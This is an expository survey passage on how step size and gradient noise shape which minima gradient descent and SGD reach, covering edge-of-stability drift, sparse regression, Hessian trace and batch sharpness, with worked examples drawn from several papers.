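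*Mind the Drift* (Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) gives an example with two training inputs, (√2, 0, 1) and (0, √2, 1), and both targets equal to B. The sparse solution, β = (0, 0, B), uses only the third feature. A denser solution is (B/√2, B/√2, 0). With α = 0.1 and no gain, every weight is log 10 ≈ 2.30, so the weighted ℓ1 norm is 2.30B for the sparse solution and 3.26B for the dense one. If the third feature alone accumulates a gain of 2, its weight rises to 3.30. The sparse solution's norm is then 3.30B, so the dense solution has the smaller norm.

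### Why large steps help SGD and hurt full-batch descent

Even and colleagues found that larger steps helped SGD recover sparse solutions but hindered full-batch gradient descent. Their main experiment used 20 noise-free training examples with 30 Gaussian features, only three of which mattered. They trained with one example per batch or with all 20, and measured the test loss at convergence for a range of step sizes. With small steps, both methods performed like gradient flow. As the steps grew, the test loss fell for SGD and rose for full-batch descent, with the largest changes just below the step size at which each method diverged.

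The total gain increases with the step size for both methods, so it cannot explain this difference. Even and colleagues show that, for Gaussian inputs, the total gain is proportional to η divided by the batch size. The methods differ in how the gain spreads over the features.

Suppose that three coefficients equal 1 and the rest are zero. At the start, when the network predicts zero, the slope for one example is minus the target times the input feature. Its expected square is 5 for the three relevant features and 3 for the others, so the gains of single-example SGD are fairly even. The full-batch slope is the average of this product over 20 examples, which is close to −1 for the relevant features and close to zero for the others. Its expected squares are 1.2 and 0.15, so full-batch descent puts about eight times as much gain on the features in the sparse solution as on the others.

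A uniform gain acts like a smaller α for every feature and brings the solution closer to the minimum ℓ₁ norm, while a non-uniform gain penalizes the correct answer. Even and colleagues observed in 100 runs that the early slopes determine the final pattern of gains, but they do not prove it. The runs used newly drawn data with 100 features, four of which mattered.

Near the edge of stability, the imbalance between features gets worse. Full-batch gradient descent first follows gradient flow towards the sparse solution. If the sharpness there exceeds 2/η, it starts to oscillate. The weights of the irrelevant features are still close to zero, and so are the gradients with respect to those weights, so only the relevant coefficients oscillate. These coefficients accumulate gain and drift towards zero while other features take over part of the fit. The run ends at a solution with sharpness just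 below 2/η, which is flatter than the sparse solution but predicts worse. In SGD with equally extreme steps, the fluctuations spread over all coefficients, much as they would with label noise.

This is a clear case of full-batch descent selecting a flatter minimum that is worse. But the theory is limited at large step sizes. The formula for the endpoint holds for any step sizes if the run converges, but calculating the gain requires the whole run. Even and colleagues prove convergence only for smaller steps, and they describe their account of the edge of stability as a source of insight, not a formal result.

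### Drift: a second correction

The endpoint formula of Even and colleagues contains a further term, which they showed to be negligible for moderate steps. Sanyal and colleagues argue that it matters for large ones and call it the drift. For one step with scaled slope z, the gain and the drift increase by

gain: −log|1 − z²|

drift: log|(1 + z)/(1 − z)| − 2z

For small z, the gain is about z² and the drift is about ⅔z³. Changing the sign of z reverses the sign of the drift but leaves the gain unchanged. In the small-α approximation, the weight of a positive coefficient in the ℓ₁ norm becomes log(1/α) plus half the sum of the gain and the drift.

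Early in training, the positive coefficients have to grow, so the slopes and the drift are negative. At z = −0.5, the gain is 0.29 and the drift is −0.10, which cancels about a third of the gain. At z = −0.9, the gain is 1.66 and the drift is −1.14, which cancels more than two thirds. Once the run starts to oscillate, successive slopes have opposite signs, so their drifts nearly cancel while their gains continue to add up.

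Sanyal and colleagues compared two step sizes in the three-feature example with B = 3.1. The run with η = 0.3 ended close to the sparse solution, while the run with η = 0.4 oscillated and put more weight on the first two features. The stability limit alone explains much of this difference. The sparse solution has sharpness of at least 2B = 6.2, which is below the threshold of 6.67 for η = 0.3 but above the threshold of 5 for η = 0.4. Every perfect fit with sharpness below 5 has a third coefficient of at most about 1.05, compared with 3.1 in the sparse solution.

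The drift contributes most when the stability limit allows several solutions. In a larger regression with 48 examples and 768 features, four of them relevant, Sanyal and colleagues calculated which solution the formula predicts with and without the drift. With the drift, the prediction converged to the solution that gradient descent actually reached, while the gain alone gave a much denser one. Gradient flow would have found a sparser solution than either.

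They also modified the update to move the gain away from features with large slopes, and this recovered the sparse coefficients much better than full-batch descent or SGD with batches of 12. The poor result for SGD qualifies the earlier finding, because gradient noise did not restore sparse recovery in this setting. In an exploratory test on an image transformer, the drift levelled off earlier than the gain, but Sanyal and colleagues treat this as only suggestive because the model's optimizer does not update each coordinate separately.

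### When lower sharpness means a larger norm

In the three-feature example, the flatter solution has the larger ℓ₁ norm. Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2025) found a similar conflict in ordinary networks (*Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*). They trained fully connected networks with full-batch gradients on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10 or from the MNIST set of handwritten digits. Within each experiment, runs with different step sizes started from the same initial parameters and stopped at the same training loss.

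Let S_max be the highest sharpness that gradient flow reaches before it attains that loss. For step sizes η below 2/S_max, the final sharpness and the norm of the parameters hardly depended on η. For larger step sizes, the final sharpness fell roughly as 2/η and the norm generally rose. The same pattern appeared in a convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer, and with several definitions of the norm.

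The step size that gave the smallest norm never gave the lowest test error. In some settings, test error was lowest at an intermediate step size and rose at larger ones, most clearly on MNIST with squared error. On CIFAR-10 with squared error, test error did not rise at larger step sizes.

Matveev and colleagues reproduce the U-shaped curve with a single training example and a diagonal network whose two layers share their weights, so that it predicts w₁²x₁ + w₂²x₂. They prove that if all inputs are positive, the solution with the smallest norm puts all its weight on the largest input, while the flattest solution puts all its weight on the smallest.

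For a concrete case, take the input (1, 2) with target 3, and suppose that the true coefficients are both 1. The perfect fits satisfy w₁² + 2w₂² = 3, and their sharpness is 4(w₁² + 4w₂²). If training picks the smallest norm that the stability limit allows, the step size determines the result:

| Step size η | Limit 2/η | Coefficients (w₁², w₂²) | Expected squared error on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
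| 0.083 or less | 24 or more | (0, 1.5) | 1.25 |
| 0.100 | 20 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| 0.125 | 16 | (2, 0.5) | 1.25 |
| 0.167 | 12 | (3, 0) | 5 |

The errors are for new inputs with independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, and for targets without noise. An actual run may not reach the bottom of the table. Matveev and colleagues found that gradient descent diverges at many step sizes for which stable minima still exist, which may be why the right-hand side of the U is often missing.

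In this model and in sparse regression, a larger step requires a flatter solution and moves it away from the one with the smallest norm. This makes the solution worse when the true coefficients are sparse and, up to a point, better when they are equal.

### What exact theorems say about the endpoint

In *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions*, Kreisler, Nacson and colleagues generalize the argument about Q to products of any number of parameters, with the loss ½(w₁w₂⋯w_D − 1)². At each step of gradient descent, they consider the sharpness of the minimum that gradient flow would reach from that point. For two parameters this sharpness is √(Q² + 4), shown in the last column of the table for the run from (2.3, 0.44). They prove that this sharpness never rises during gradient descent if the starting point meets a weak condition. The run from (3, 0.1)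 does not meet that condition, since |Q| increased on its third step.

Kreisler and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the quantity's limit. If the quantity equals (2 − δ)/η at some step, with δ between 0 and 0.4, and the loss at that step is small compared with δ², then the limit is at least 2(1 − δ)/η. With η = 0.4 and δ = 0.1, the final sharpness must lie between 4.5 and 4.75. The run from (2.3, 0.44) had a loss of 0.066 when it passed the threshold, which is far too large for this guarantee to apply, and its final sharpness was below the formula's lower bound. They also tracked the quantity in image classifiers, including a ResNet on CIFAR-10, but their proof covers only scalar products.

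A different loss can make the endpoint much more precise. Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, studies losses of the form l(xy), where l is a smooth function with a minimum. The result depends on

α = 3(l‴)² − l⁗l″

evaluated at that minimum, where the primes count derivatives. If α is positive, the swings of xy settle into a stable alternation between two values instead of growing. As x and y slowly become more balanced, the alternation shrinks, and the run converges with a sharpness of

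2/η − 3(l″)⁴η/α

plus smaller terms. For cross-entropy with a target probability q strictly between 0 and 1, α works out at 2v²(1 − 3v), where v = q(1 − q), and this is always positive. With q = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the formula puts the final sharpness only 0.002 below the threshold of 20.

Squared error has l‴ = l⁗ = 0, so α is zero and the theorem does not apply. That fits the three runs above, which ended at very different distances below the threshold. Even for a loss the theorem covers, gradient descent must start near a minimum whose sharpness slightly exceeds 2/η, and η must be small enough. The final sharpness then determines x and y up to swapping them and reversing both signs, but only because the minima form a curve.

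*A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Gan, 2026) extends the analysis to manifolds of any dimension. The parameters swing at right angles to the manifold while drifting along it towards lower sharpness. A coefficient built from the third and fourth derivatives of the loss determines whether the swings stay bounded. For ½(1 − xy)², the coefficient is 16η/S² at a minimum with sharpness S. This is positive, so the theorem covers this model too.

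The theorem shows that gradient descent converges to the manifold if it starts close enough to a minimum whose sharpness is exactly 2/η. It requires a positive coefficient, a single largest eigenvalue, zero curvature only along the manifold, and a sharpness that changes along the manifold. It does not identify which point gradient descent converges to. Gan cites preliminary evidence that the coefficient is positive in fully connected networks and notes that no theory explains why. A single largest eigenvalue is a harder condition to meet, because several eigenvalues usually reach the threshold in real training.

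Ordinary cross-entropy has no finite minimum once a classifier gets every training example right, so what matters is the direction in which the parameters grow. Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent*, study linear classifiers on separable data, where some linear boundary classifies every example correctly. For symmetric datasets, they prove that large steps lead in the limit to the same direction as small ones, the max-margin direction, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples.

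The step size does affect the classifier at any given time. During the unstable phase, its components perpendicular to the max-margin direction can grow, and in some datasets they take very long to fade. Because real training stops at a finite time, this temporary bias could matter in practice, although the proof covers only linear models with symmetric data.

*A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* reaches a similar conclusion for a network with two hidden units. The data are the points −1, 0 and 1, with 0 in one class and the other two points in the other. If the parameters stay in the region where the network can learn, they grow in the same direction for every constant step size, and the boundaries between the classes approach −½ and ½. The step size changes only fixed offsets in the parameters, which become negligible as the parameters grow.

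However, a step that is too large can take the network out of that region by switching off both hidden units for all three points. The gradient with respect to their weights is then zero, and the network never recovers. In this model, the step size helps determine whether training succeeds but does not affect which classifier a successful run approaches.

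## Theories of selection by gradient noise

In the xy model, label noise kept moving the parameters towards balance long after full-batch gradient descent would have stopped. Theories of gradient noise describe two separate effects in larger networks. Noise destabilizes some minima where full-batch training could stay, and if it persists at zero loss, it makes the parameters drift along the manifold of minima.

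### Curvature that differs between examples

Suppose a model has one parameter and a minimum that fits every training example perfectly, and the loss on example i is ½aᵢx², where x is the distance from the minimum. An SGD step on example i alone multiplies x by 1 − ηaᵢ, while a full-batch step multiplies it by 1 − ηa, where a is the average curvature. *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning* (Wu, Ma and E, 2018) used this difference to explain why SGD leaves some minima that are stable for full-batch descent.

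"How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning" describes a problem with two training examples and two minima, each with an average curvature of 2. At the first minimum, both examples have curvature 2. At the second, one has curvature 0.2 and the other 3.8. With η = 0.7, a full-batch step multiplies the displacement from either minimum by −0.4, so both are stable under full-batch gradient descent. But at the second minimum, a single-example step multiplies the displacement by 0.86 or −1.66, depending on the example, so the mean squared displacement grows by a factor of 1.75 per step. In the paper's simulation, SGD started 10⁻⁵ away from the second minimum and converged to the first.

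Wu and colleagues call the standard deviation of the aᵢ the non-uniformity, s. For random batches of B out of n examples, the mean squared displacement does not grow if

(1 − ηa)² + η²s²(n − B)/(B(n − 1)) ≤ 1

With the full batch, B = n and the second term vanishes, which leaves a ≤ 2/η. For smaller batches, each term must be at most 1 by itself, so the condition implies two limits:

a ≤ 2/η, s ≤ (1/η)√(B(n − 1)/(n − B))

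The second limit is about √B/η when the batch is a small part of the dataset. A larger step size tightens both limits, while a smaller batch tightens only the limit on s. With many parameters, a becomes the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and s measures how much the Hessians of single examples differ. The matrix version of the condition guarantees stability, but a minimum that fails it may still be stable.

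Wu and colleagues tested the limits on small networks trained with squared error. In a convolutional network trained on 1,000 images of aeroplanes and cars with η = 0.01, the non-uniformity was about 350 with full batches and about 100 with batches of four, for which the limit is 200. They also restarted training from a minimum that full-batch descent had found with η = 0.1 on 1,000 images of clothing, where the sharpness was 19.7 and the non-uniformity was 45.2. SGD with the same step size left this minimum with batches of one and four, for which the limits on non-uniformity are 10 and 20. Full-batch descent also left it when they raised η to 0.3, which lowers the limit on sharpness to 6.7. Test accuracy rose by less than one point each time, from 80.04% to 80.73% with batches of one, 80.40% with batches of four and 80.26% with the larger step size.

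### A limit on the trace

Smaller batches also led to lower sharpness in these experiments, although the limit on a does not depend on the batch size. Wu and colleagues found that s and a were roughly proportional across their trained networks, so anything that limits s also tends to lower a. They did not derive this relationship.

*The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) connects noise to flatness more directly. It shows that stability under SGD limits the trace of the Hessian to 2/η, whatever the size of the model or the dataset. A special case shows why. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the network's output on example i. At a perfect fit under squared error, the Hessian is the average of the matrices gᵢgᵢᵀ, so its trace is the average of ‖gᵢ‖². A step on example i changes a small displacement δ into δ − η(gᵢ·δ)gᵢ, and the squared length of δ changes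 by

−η(2 − η‖gᵢ‖²)(gᵢ·δ)²

If all the gᵢ have the same length, ‖gᵢ‖² equals the trace. Any step that changes the displacement then shortens it if the trace is below 2/η and lengthens it if the trace is above 2/η.

The trace can be much larger than the largest eigenvalue. If the output gradients of 1,000 examples have equal length and are perpendicular to one another, the Hessian has 1,000 equal eigenvalues. Single-example SGD then requires a sharpness 1,000 times lower than full-batch descent does at the same step size. If all the gradients are parallel, both methods have the same sharpness limit.

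### Average growth and typical growth

These conditions use the mean squared displacement, which a few unusual runs can dominate. Suppose two examples have curvatures 1 and 5 and η = 0.5. Single-example steps multiply the displacement by 0.5 or −1.5, so its mean square grows by a factor of 1.25 per step. But a typical run takes about equally many steps of each kind, and one of each multiplies the distance by 0.75. After 100 steps, the typical distance has shrunk by a factor of more than a million, while the mean squared distance has grown by a factor of about five billion.

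*A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) therefore judges stability by a different quantity, λ, the long-run average change per step in the logarithm of the size of a small displacement from the minimum. Under some further technical assumptions, a minimum is stable for SGD if λ is negative. In the example with curvatures 1 and 5, λ is ½ log 0.75, or about −0.14, so SGD can settle at a minimum that the mean-square condition rules out. The earlier minimum with curvatures 0.2 and 3.8 is unstable by both criteria. The mean-square limits may thus overstate how many minima noise excludes.

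These criteria all describe which minima SGD can stay at. Once a run reaches a stable minimum with zero loss, every example's gradient is zero, so mini-batch SGD stops moving, as full-batch descent does.

### Why label noise produces a drift

Label noise keeps the updates from vanishing at zero loss. In *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) proved that, for squared error with this noise, a zero-loss solution attracts nearby runs if and only if it locally minimizes the trace of the Hessian among zero-loss solutions. At zero loss, this trace is the average of ‖gᵢ‖², where gᵢ is the gradient of the model's output on example i.

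The drift comes from the same cubic term as self-stabilization. Consider an eigenvector of the Hessian with curvature λ, and let the label errors have variance σ². As in the xy model, the random kicks balance the pull back towards the minimum. For single-example steps, the variance of the displacement settles at

v = ησ²/(2 − ηλ)

A more curved direction receives stronger kicks but also pulls the parameters back faster. For small η these effects cancel, and v is about ησ²/2 in every curved direction. A displacement x along an eigenvector adds ½x²∇λ to the gradient, as in the third-order derivation. Averaged over time and summed over all curved directions, this becomes

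½(ησ²/2)Σ∇λᵢ = (ησ²/4)∇tr H

The parameters therefore drift by about η²σ²/4 times the downhill slope of the trace at each step. This drift accumulates along the manifold because the loss resists only movement off it. At the edge of stability, by contrast, the parameters oscillate persistently only along directions at the threshold, and the cubic term acts only on the eigenvalues of those directions.

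### How long the drift takes

Because the drift per step is proportional to η², a noticeable change takes on the order of 1/η² steps, while reaching the manifold takes only about 1/η. Blanc and colleagues analyzed about η^(−1.6) steps, in which the parameters move about η^0.4. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) extended the analysis to the full 1/η² steps. With η = 0.01 and constants ignored, reaching the manifold takes 100 steps, the local analysis covers about 1,600, and the full drift takes 10,000.

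Blanc and colleagues used SGD to try to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements. The training error quickly fell to zero with and without label noise. The test error stayed high without the noise but fell to zero with it, though much later, after a time proportional to 1/η².

For label noise, Li and colleagues prove that the path along the manifold is deterministic in the limit of small η, so two runs with the same start but different noise would follow nearly the same path. In curve-fitting experiments by Blanc and colleagues, runs with label noise ended at similar simple curves even from different random starts, while the results of runs without label noise still visibly depended on their initialization.

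Li and colleagues also prove that label noise helps in sparse regression with a network that writes each coefficient as a difference of squares, u² − v². On this network's manifold of minima, lowering the trace amounts to lowering a weighted ℓ₁ norm. If κ of the d coefficients are nonzero, label-noise SGD needs on the order of κ log d examples, while full-batch descent needs on the order of d. Ignoring constants, that is roughly 35 examples compared with 1,000 when κ = 5 and d = 1,000.

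The comparison favors noise, however, because the full-batch result assumes initial weights so large that the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features, whose curvature large steps cannot change. Full-batch descent from small initial weights can also find sparse solutions, as it did for the diagonal networks in the previous section.

### Two minima that the trace and the largest eigenvalue rank differently

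The trace is the right quantity only for small steps. For larger ones, Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, proved that label-noise SGD comes close to a stationary point of the training loss plus a multiple ησ²/B of

R = −(1/2η) Σ log(1 − ηλᵢ/2)

The variance has 2 − ηλ in its denominator, so the swings are larger in directions close to the threshold. For small η, R is about a quarter of the trace. As the largest eigenvalue approaches 2/η, its term outgrows the others, and R depends mostly on the sharpness. The theorem requires η to stay below the threshold by a fixed margin and ησ²/B to be small, so at large step sizes it applies only when batches are large or the noise is weak.

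Suppose that a network with three training examples has two perfect fits, A and B:

| | Minimum A | Minimum B |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero eigenvalues | 18, 1, 1 | 10, 10, 10 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 18 | 10 |
| Trace | 20 | 30 |
| R at η = 0.01 | 5.22 | 7.69 |
| R at η = 0.05 | 6.48 | 8.63 |
| R at η = 0.10 | 12.03 | 10.40 |

B is flatter when measured by the largest eigenvalue, but A is flatter when measured by the trace. R is lower at A for small step sizes and lower at B once the step size η exceeds about 0.092. Because R describes a gradual drift, this difference determines where a run ends only if A and B are connected by a path along the manifold on which R keeps decreasing.

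The stability limits of full-batch descent and single-example SGD can also favor different minima without label noise. At η = 0.08 the limit 2/η is 25, so full-batch descent can stay at either minimum. Single-example SGD cannot stay at B, whose trace is 30, but it can stay at A if the three output gradients have equal length. At η = 0.12 the limit falls to 16.7, and full-batch descent can stay at B but not at A, while single-example SGD can stay at neither under the mean-square criterion. Noise can thus select the minimum with the higher largest eigenvalue.

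Damian and colleagues tested label noise on a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, starting from two networks that already classified every training image correctly. One came from full-batch training and had 76% test accuracy. The other had first memorized random labels, as in the earlier experiment by Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas, and had 48% test accuracy. Both networks were then trained further with batches of 256 and each label randomly changed with probability 0.2. The first reached the accuracy of ordinary SGD from a random start, and the second came within one percentage point of it. The trace fell as accuracy rose, and larger step sizes strengthened the effect. These runs show that label noise can overcome a bad start, but not that the lower trace caused the improvement, because changing the labels also changes what the network learns to output.

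### Noise that does not lower the trace

Label noise favors a small Hessian trace because its covariance is proportional to the Hessian. Li and colleagues derive the limiting motion for any noise covariance, and other kinds of noise reduce other quantities. For example, noise of equal strength in all directions makes the parameters swing more widely in directions of lower curvature, and the resulting drift reduces the sum of the logarithms of the Hessian's nonzero eigenvalues. Such noise also moves the parameters randomly along the manifold, so runs from the same start end at different points.

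Uneven noise can even raise the sharpness. Consider the loss

L(x, y, z) = ½(10 − z)x² + ½(10 + 3z)y²

near z = 0. The points with x = y = 0 are minima, with curvatures 10 − z and 10 + 3z. If noise acts only on x, the parameters drift towards larger z, because this lowers the curvature along x. The other curvature rises three times as fast, so both the largest eigenvalue and the trace increase. With equal swings in x and y, the drift would go the other way. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) takes up this question with an exactly solvable model.

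Ordinary mini-batch noise does not always make SGD reduce a fixed measure of flatness. Damian and colleagues show that each point on the manifold has its own local penalty, a weighted sum of curvatures, and that the weights in this sum can change as the parameters move. They construct an example in which mini-batch SGD cycles forever, which would be impossible if it were steadily lowering a single quantity.

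### A lasting drift without sampling noise

A drift at zero loss does not require random batches or labels. Arora, Li and Panigrahi (2022), in *Understanding Gradient Descent on Edge of Stability in Deep Learning*, derive one for two full-batch methods. The first is normalized gradient descent:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇L/‖∇L‖

This is the simplified RMSProp described earlier, with no memory in ν, so the parameters keep jumping across the valley. The second method applies ordinary gradient descent to √L instead of L. Near a minimum with L = ½Sx², √L is √(S/2)|x|. Its slope does not shrink as x approaches zero, so this method cannot settle either.

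In both methods, the oscillation lines up with the sharpest direction. When normalized descent swings η/2 to each side, its effective step size is 2/λ₁, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Each step then multiplies any displacement along a direction with smaller curvature λ₂ by 1 − 2λ₂/λ₁. This factor lies between −1 and 1, so the displacement shrinks toward zero.

The remaining oscillation lowers λ₁ through the cubic term. Per step, the drift along the manifold is

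- −(η²/4)∇log λ₁ for normalized gradient descent
- −(η²/8)∇λ₁ for gradient descent on √L

with each gradient restricted to directions within the manifold. The first rate agrees with the central flow for simplified RMSProp. In both cases, the drift takes on the order of 1/η² steps, as with label noise.

Arora and colleagues use the loss (1 + x²)y² as an illustration. Its minima lie along y = 0 and have sharpness 2(1 + x²). With η = 0.1 and a start near x = 1, ordinary gradient descent settles almost immediately, because the sharpness of 4 is far below the threshold of 20. Normalized gradient descent lowers x by about 0.0025 per step at first. By the formula above, it reaches x = 0.1, where the sharpness is 2.02, after about 560 steps and continues towards the flattest minimum at x = 0.

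The proof by Arora and colleagues adds a random perturbation of order η¹⁰⁰ to the parameters about every η^(−0.1) steps. For η = 0.01, the perturbation is of order 10⁻²⁰⁰. It guards against swings that are larger on one side than the other, such as 0.1η and 0.9η. These uneven swings can be unstable in the less curved directions, and the perturbation provides a small displacement in those directions that can grow and restore the balance. Arora and colleagues suspect that the theory does not need the perturbation. They added no noise in their experiments, but they note that rounding errors may have had the same effect.

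The theorem also assumes a smooth loss, a small enough η and a largest eigenvalue that is unique everywhere on the manifold. In the paper's experiments, both methods lowered the sharpness of a VGG-16 trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error. In a smaller network trained on 1,000 handwritten digits, normalized descent closely followed the predicted flow in parameter space.

These results apply near the manifold of minima, whereas the edge of stability usually begins well before the loss approaches zero. They also do not cover ordinary gradient descent on L, whose steps shrink with the gradient. The methods compare as follows:

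| Method | Source of the oscillation | Quantity limited or lowered | Does the movement stop below a threshold? | Does it continue at zero loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch gradient descent | Sharpness above 2/η | Largest eigenvalue | Yes, below 2/η | Only from an unstable minimum |
| Mini-batch SGD, clean labels | Differences between examples, plus the step size | Sharpness and non-uniformity; the trace in some cases | Yes, once the minimum is stable | Only from an unstable minimum |
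| SGD with label noise | New errors in the targets | Trace for small steps; mostly the largest eigenvalue near 2/η | No | Yes |
| Normalized gradient descent | Steps of fixed length | Logarithm of the largest eigenvalue | No | Yes |
| Gradient descent on √L | A slope that does not vanish at the minimum | Largest eigenvalue | No | Yes |

Mini-batch SGD with clean labels may behave more like label-noise SGD when the network cannot fit its data. Blanc and colleagues point out that randomly adding +δ or −δ to each label is equivalent to ordinary SGD on a dataset containing every input twice, once with target y + δ and once with y − δ. No network can fit both copies, so the noise never disappears. They suggest that a large and difficult dataset might have a similar effect without added noise, but they do not prove it. The resulting drift would lower the trace of the Hessian only if the mini-batch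 noise covariance were close to a multiple of the Hessian.

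## Experiments that separate noise from step size

Varying the batch size at a fixed step size changes the gradient noise but not the threshold 2/η. In such experiments, the sharpness still rises and levels off, but at a lower value when the batches are smaller. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis, 2026) adds noise to the two-variable system that describes full-batch oscillation to derive how far below 2/η the sharpness levels off.

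### Noise in the two-variable system

As before, x is the displacement along the sharpest direction, y is the sharpness minus 2/η, and α and β set the strength of sharpening and self-stabilization. Let ζ be the part of the gradient noise that lies along the sharpest direction, with mean zero and variance σ². Each step then adds a random kick to x:

xₜ₊₁ = −(1 + ηyₜ)xₜ − ηζₜ

The equation for y does not change on average, because noise along the gradient of the sharpness averages to zero.

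Suppose that the system reaches a steady state in which the averages of y and x² no longer change. The sharpness can hold steady only if the average of x² is 2α/β, as it is without noise. Squaring the equation for x and averaging, with y replaced by its average ȳ, gives

2α/β = (1 + ηȳ)²(2α/β) + η²σ²

The noise adds η²σ² to the mean square at every step, so the factor (1 + ηȳ)² must be less than 1 to compensate. Since ηȳ is small, this factor is about 1 + 2ηȳ, and therefore

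ȳ = −ηβσ²/(4α)

The average sharpness is ηβσ²/(4α) below 2/η. With η = 0.1 and α = β = 1, as in the earlier numerical example, the threshold is 20. Noise with variance 40 would lower the average sharpness to about 19.

The noise keeps the swings going at a sharpness where they would otherwise die out, without making them larger on average. Swings of the usual size are enough to stop the sharpness from rising. If α is smaller, the balance requires smaller swings, so noise supplies a larger share of them and the gap is wider. With the full batch, σ² is zero and the gap disappears.

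Liao and colleagues simulated this system with η = 0.01 and 2α/β = 0.5. As they raised the noise, the average of x² stayed at 0.5, but the regular cycle broke up and the average sharpness fell.

They also prove that, with high probability and for a limited number of steps, SGD stays close to a noisy version of the path that Damian and colleagues predicted. The proof keeps most of the earlier conditions, including a single eigenvalue at the threshold, and adds an upper limit on the noise. The formula for the gap also assumes that α, β and the sharpest direction stay constant and that y is nearly uncorrelated with x².

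### The gap in trained networks

Liao and colleagues tested the formula on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error and plain SGD. With η = 0.01, the threshold is 200. They averaged the last 20 sharpness measurements of each run and repeated the runs with three to five seeds.

| Network | Full batch | Batches of 50 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, tanh | 207.8 | 190.8 | 17 |
| Convolutional, tanh | about 202 | about 131 | about 71 |

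A fully connected ReLU network had a gap of about 16. The full-batch values were slightly above 200, so Liao and colleagues measured the gap from the full-batch value rather than from 2/η.

The noise variance is roughly proportional to 1/b, where b is the batch size. If nothing else in the formula changes, the gap should also be roughly proportional to 1/b, which gives a slope of −1 on a log-log plot. The fitted slope for the fully connected tanh network was −1.27. Sampling without replacement explains some of the difference, because it makes the noise variance proportional to (n − b)/b, where n is the dataset size. This falls faster than 1/b as the batch approaches the full dataset. For batches of 50 to 1,000 out of 5,000 examples, the expected slope steepens to about −1.07. The measured noise variance had a slope of −1.21, so the gap was close to proportional to it.

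These results mainly test how the gap scales with batch size, not its absolute size. The formula requires α on the smooth constrained path, where it should be positive, but Liao and colleagues measured α on the oscillating SGD path, where it was often negative. They therefore rescaled βσ² to match the gap at a batch size of 50 before comparing the two.

It is also unclear how the gap depends on step size. The formula contains a factor of η, but with batches of 200 the gap was 4.27 at η = 0.005 and 2.29 at η = 0.02. Liao and colleagues attribute this to changes in α and β, which depend on where training settles. Without reliable values for α, the formula cannot predict how the gap changes with step size.

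With cross-entropy, the sharpness of the same convolutional network behaved similarly at every batch size. It peaked at about 85 to 105, below the threshold of 200, and then fell to between 14 and 18. In these experiments, noise lowered the sharpness noticeably only where training reached the edge of stability.

### Batch sharpness

SGD shows loss spikes even when the full-batch sharpness is well below 2/η. In *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) attribute these spikes to the curvature of the mini-batch losses.

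Let g_B be the gradient of the loss on batch B, and H_B the Hessian of that loss. To second order, an SGD step changes the loss on its own batch by

−η‖g_B‖² + ½η² g_BᵀH_B g_B

The slope lowers the loss and the curvature raises it. Averaged over all batches, the two effects cancel when

E[g_BᵀH_B g_B] / E[‖g_B‖²] = 2/η

The left-hand side is the batch sharpness. When it exceeds 2/η, the average step raises the loss on the very batch that produced it.

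A model with two parameters and two training examples shows why the full-batch sharpness can be lower than the batch sharpness. Let the losses on the two examples be 10x² and 10y². Each example's gradient points along the only direction in which its loss is curved, and the curvature there is 20, so the batch sharpness with one example per batch is 20. The full loss is the average, 5x² + 5y², which has curvature 10 in every direction. At η = 0.1, 2/η is 20, so single-example SGD is at its threshold, while the full-batch sharpness is only half of 2/η.

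Real batches overlap more than this, but a batch gradient still tends to point in directions where that batch's own loss is strongly curved, while averaging over the dataset dilutes any curvature that the examples do not share. Larger batches are more alike, so the difference between the batch's curvature and the dataset's in those directions shrinks as the batch grows.

Andreyev and Beneventano measured batch sharpness and full-batch sharpness in a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small ResNet, mostly on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error. The batch sharpness rose to 2/η and hovered there at every batch size. At that point the full-batch sharpness stopped rising, and any later change was a decrease. Smaller batches always made the full-batch sharpness plateau at a lower level. Above a critical batch size, which depended on the step size, the plateau approached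 the level reached with full-batch gradient descent.

They then changed the batch size partway through training and kept the step size fixed. A smaller batch caused a spike in the loss, after which the batch sharpness returned to 2/η and the full-batch sharpness settled at a lower value. The full-batch sharpness had been below 2/η all along, so it could not have caused the spike by exceeding that limit. A larger batch instead restarted progressive sharpening. Because only the batch size was changed, this is strong evidence that noise adds to the effect of the step size.

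### Bouncing without instability

A ratio close to 2/η does not by itself prove that curvature is limiting a run. On a quadratic loss with noisy gradients, SGD bounces around the minimum forever, even when the curvature is far below the 2/η threshold. Once the average loss has levelled off, each step's expected decrease in loss from the slope equals its expected increase from the curvature, so another ratio, E[g_BᵀHg_B]/‖∇L‖², where H is the full-batch Hessian, is about 2/η however flat the minimum is.

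In Andreyev and Beneventano's networks, this second ratio was close to 2/η for most of training, including while the sharpness was still rising. To distinguish harmless bouncing from instability, they raised the step size or cut the batch size at different times. Before the batch sharpness had reached 2/η, the change only made the bouncing larger. Afterwards, it caused a loss spike and moved the parameters to a different region.

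They also prove that if batch sharpness exceeds 2/η by a small margin, the average squared length of the batch gradients grows exponentially on a local quadratic approximation. They do not fully explain why batch sharpness settles at 2/η, or give a formula for the full-batch plateau. Their experiments cover only image classification and leave out momentum and Adam.

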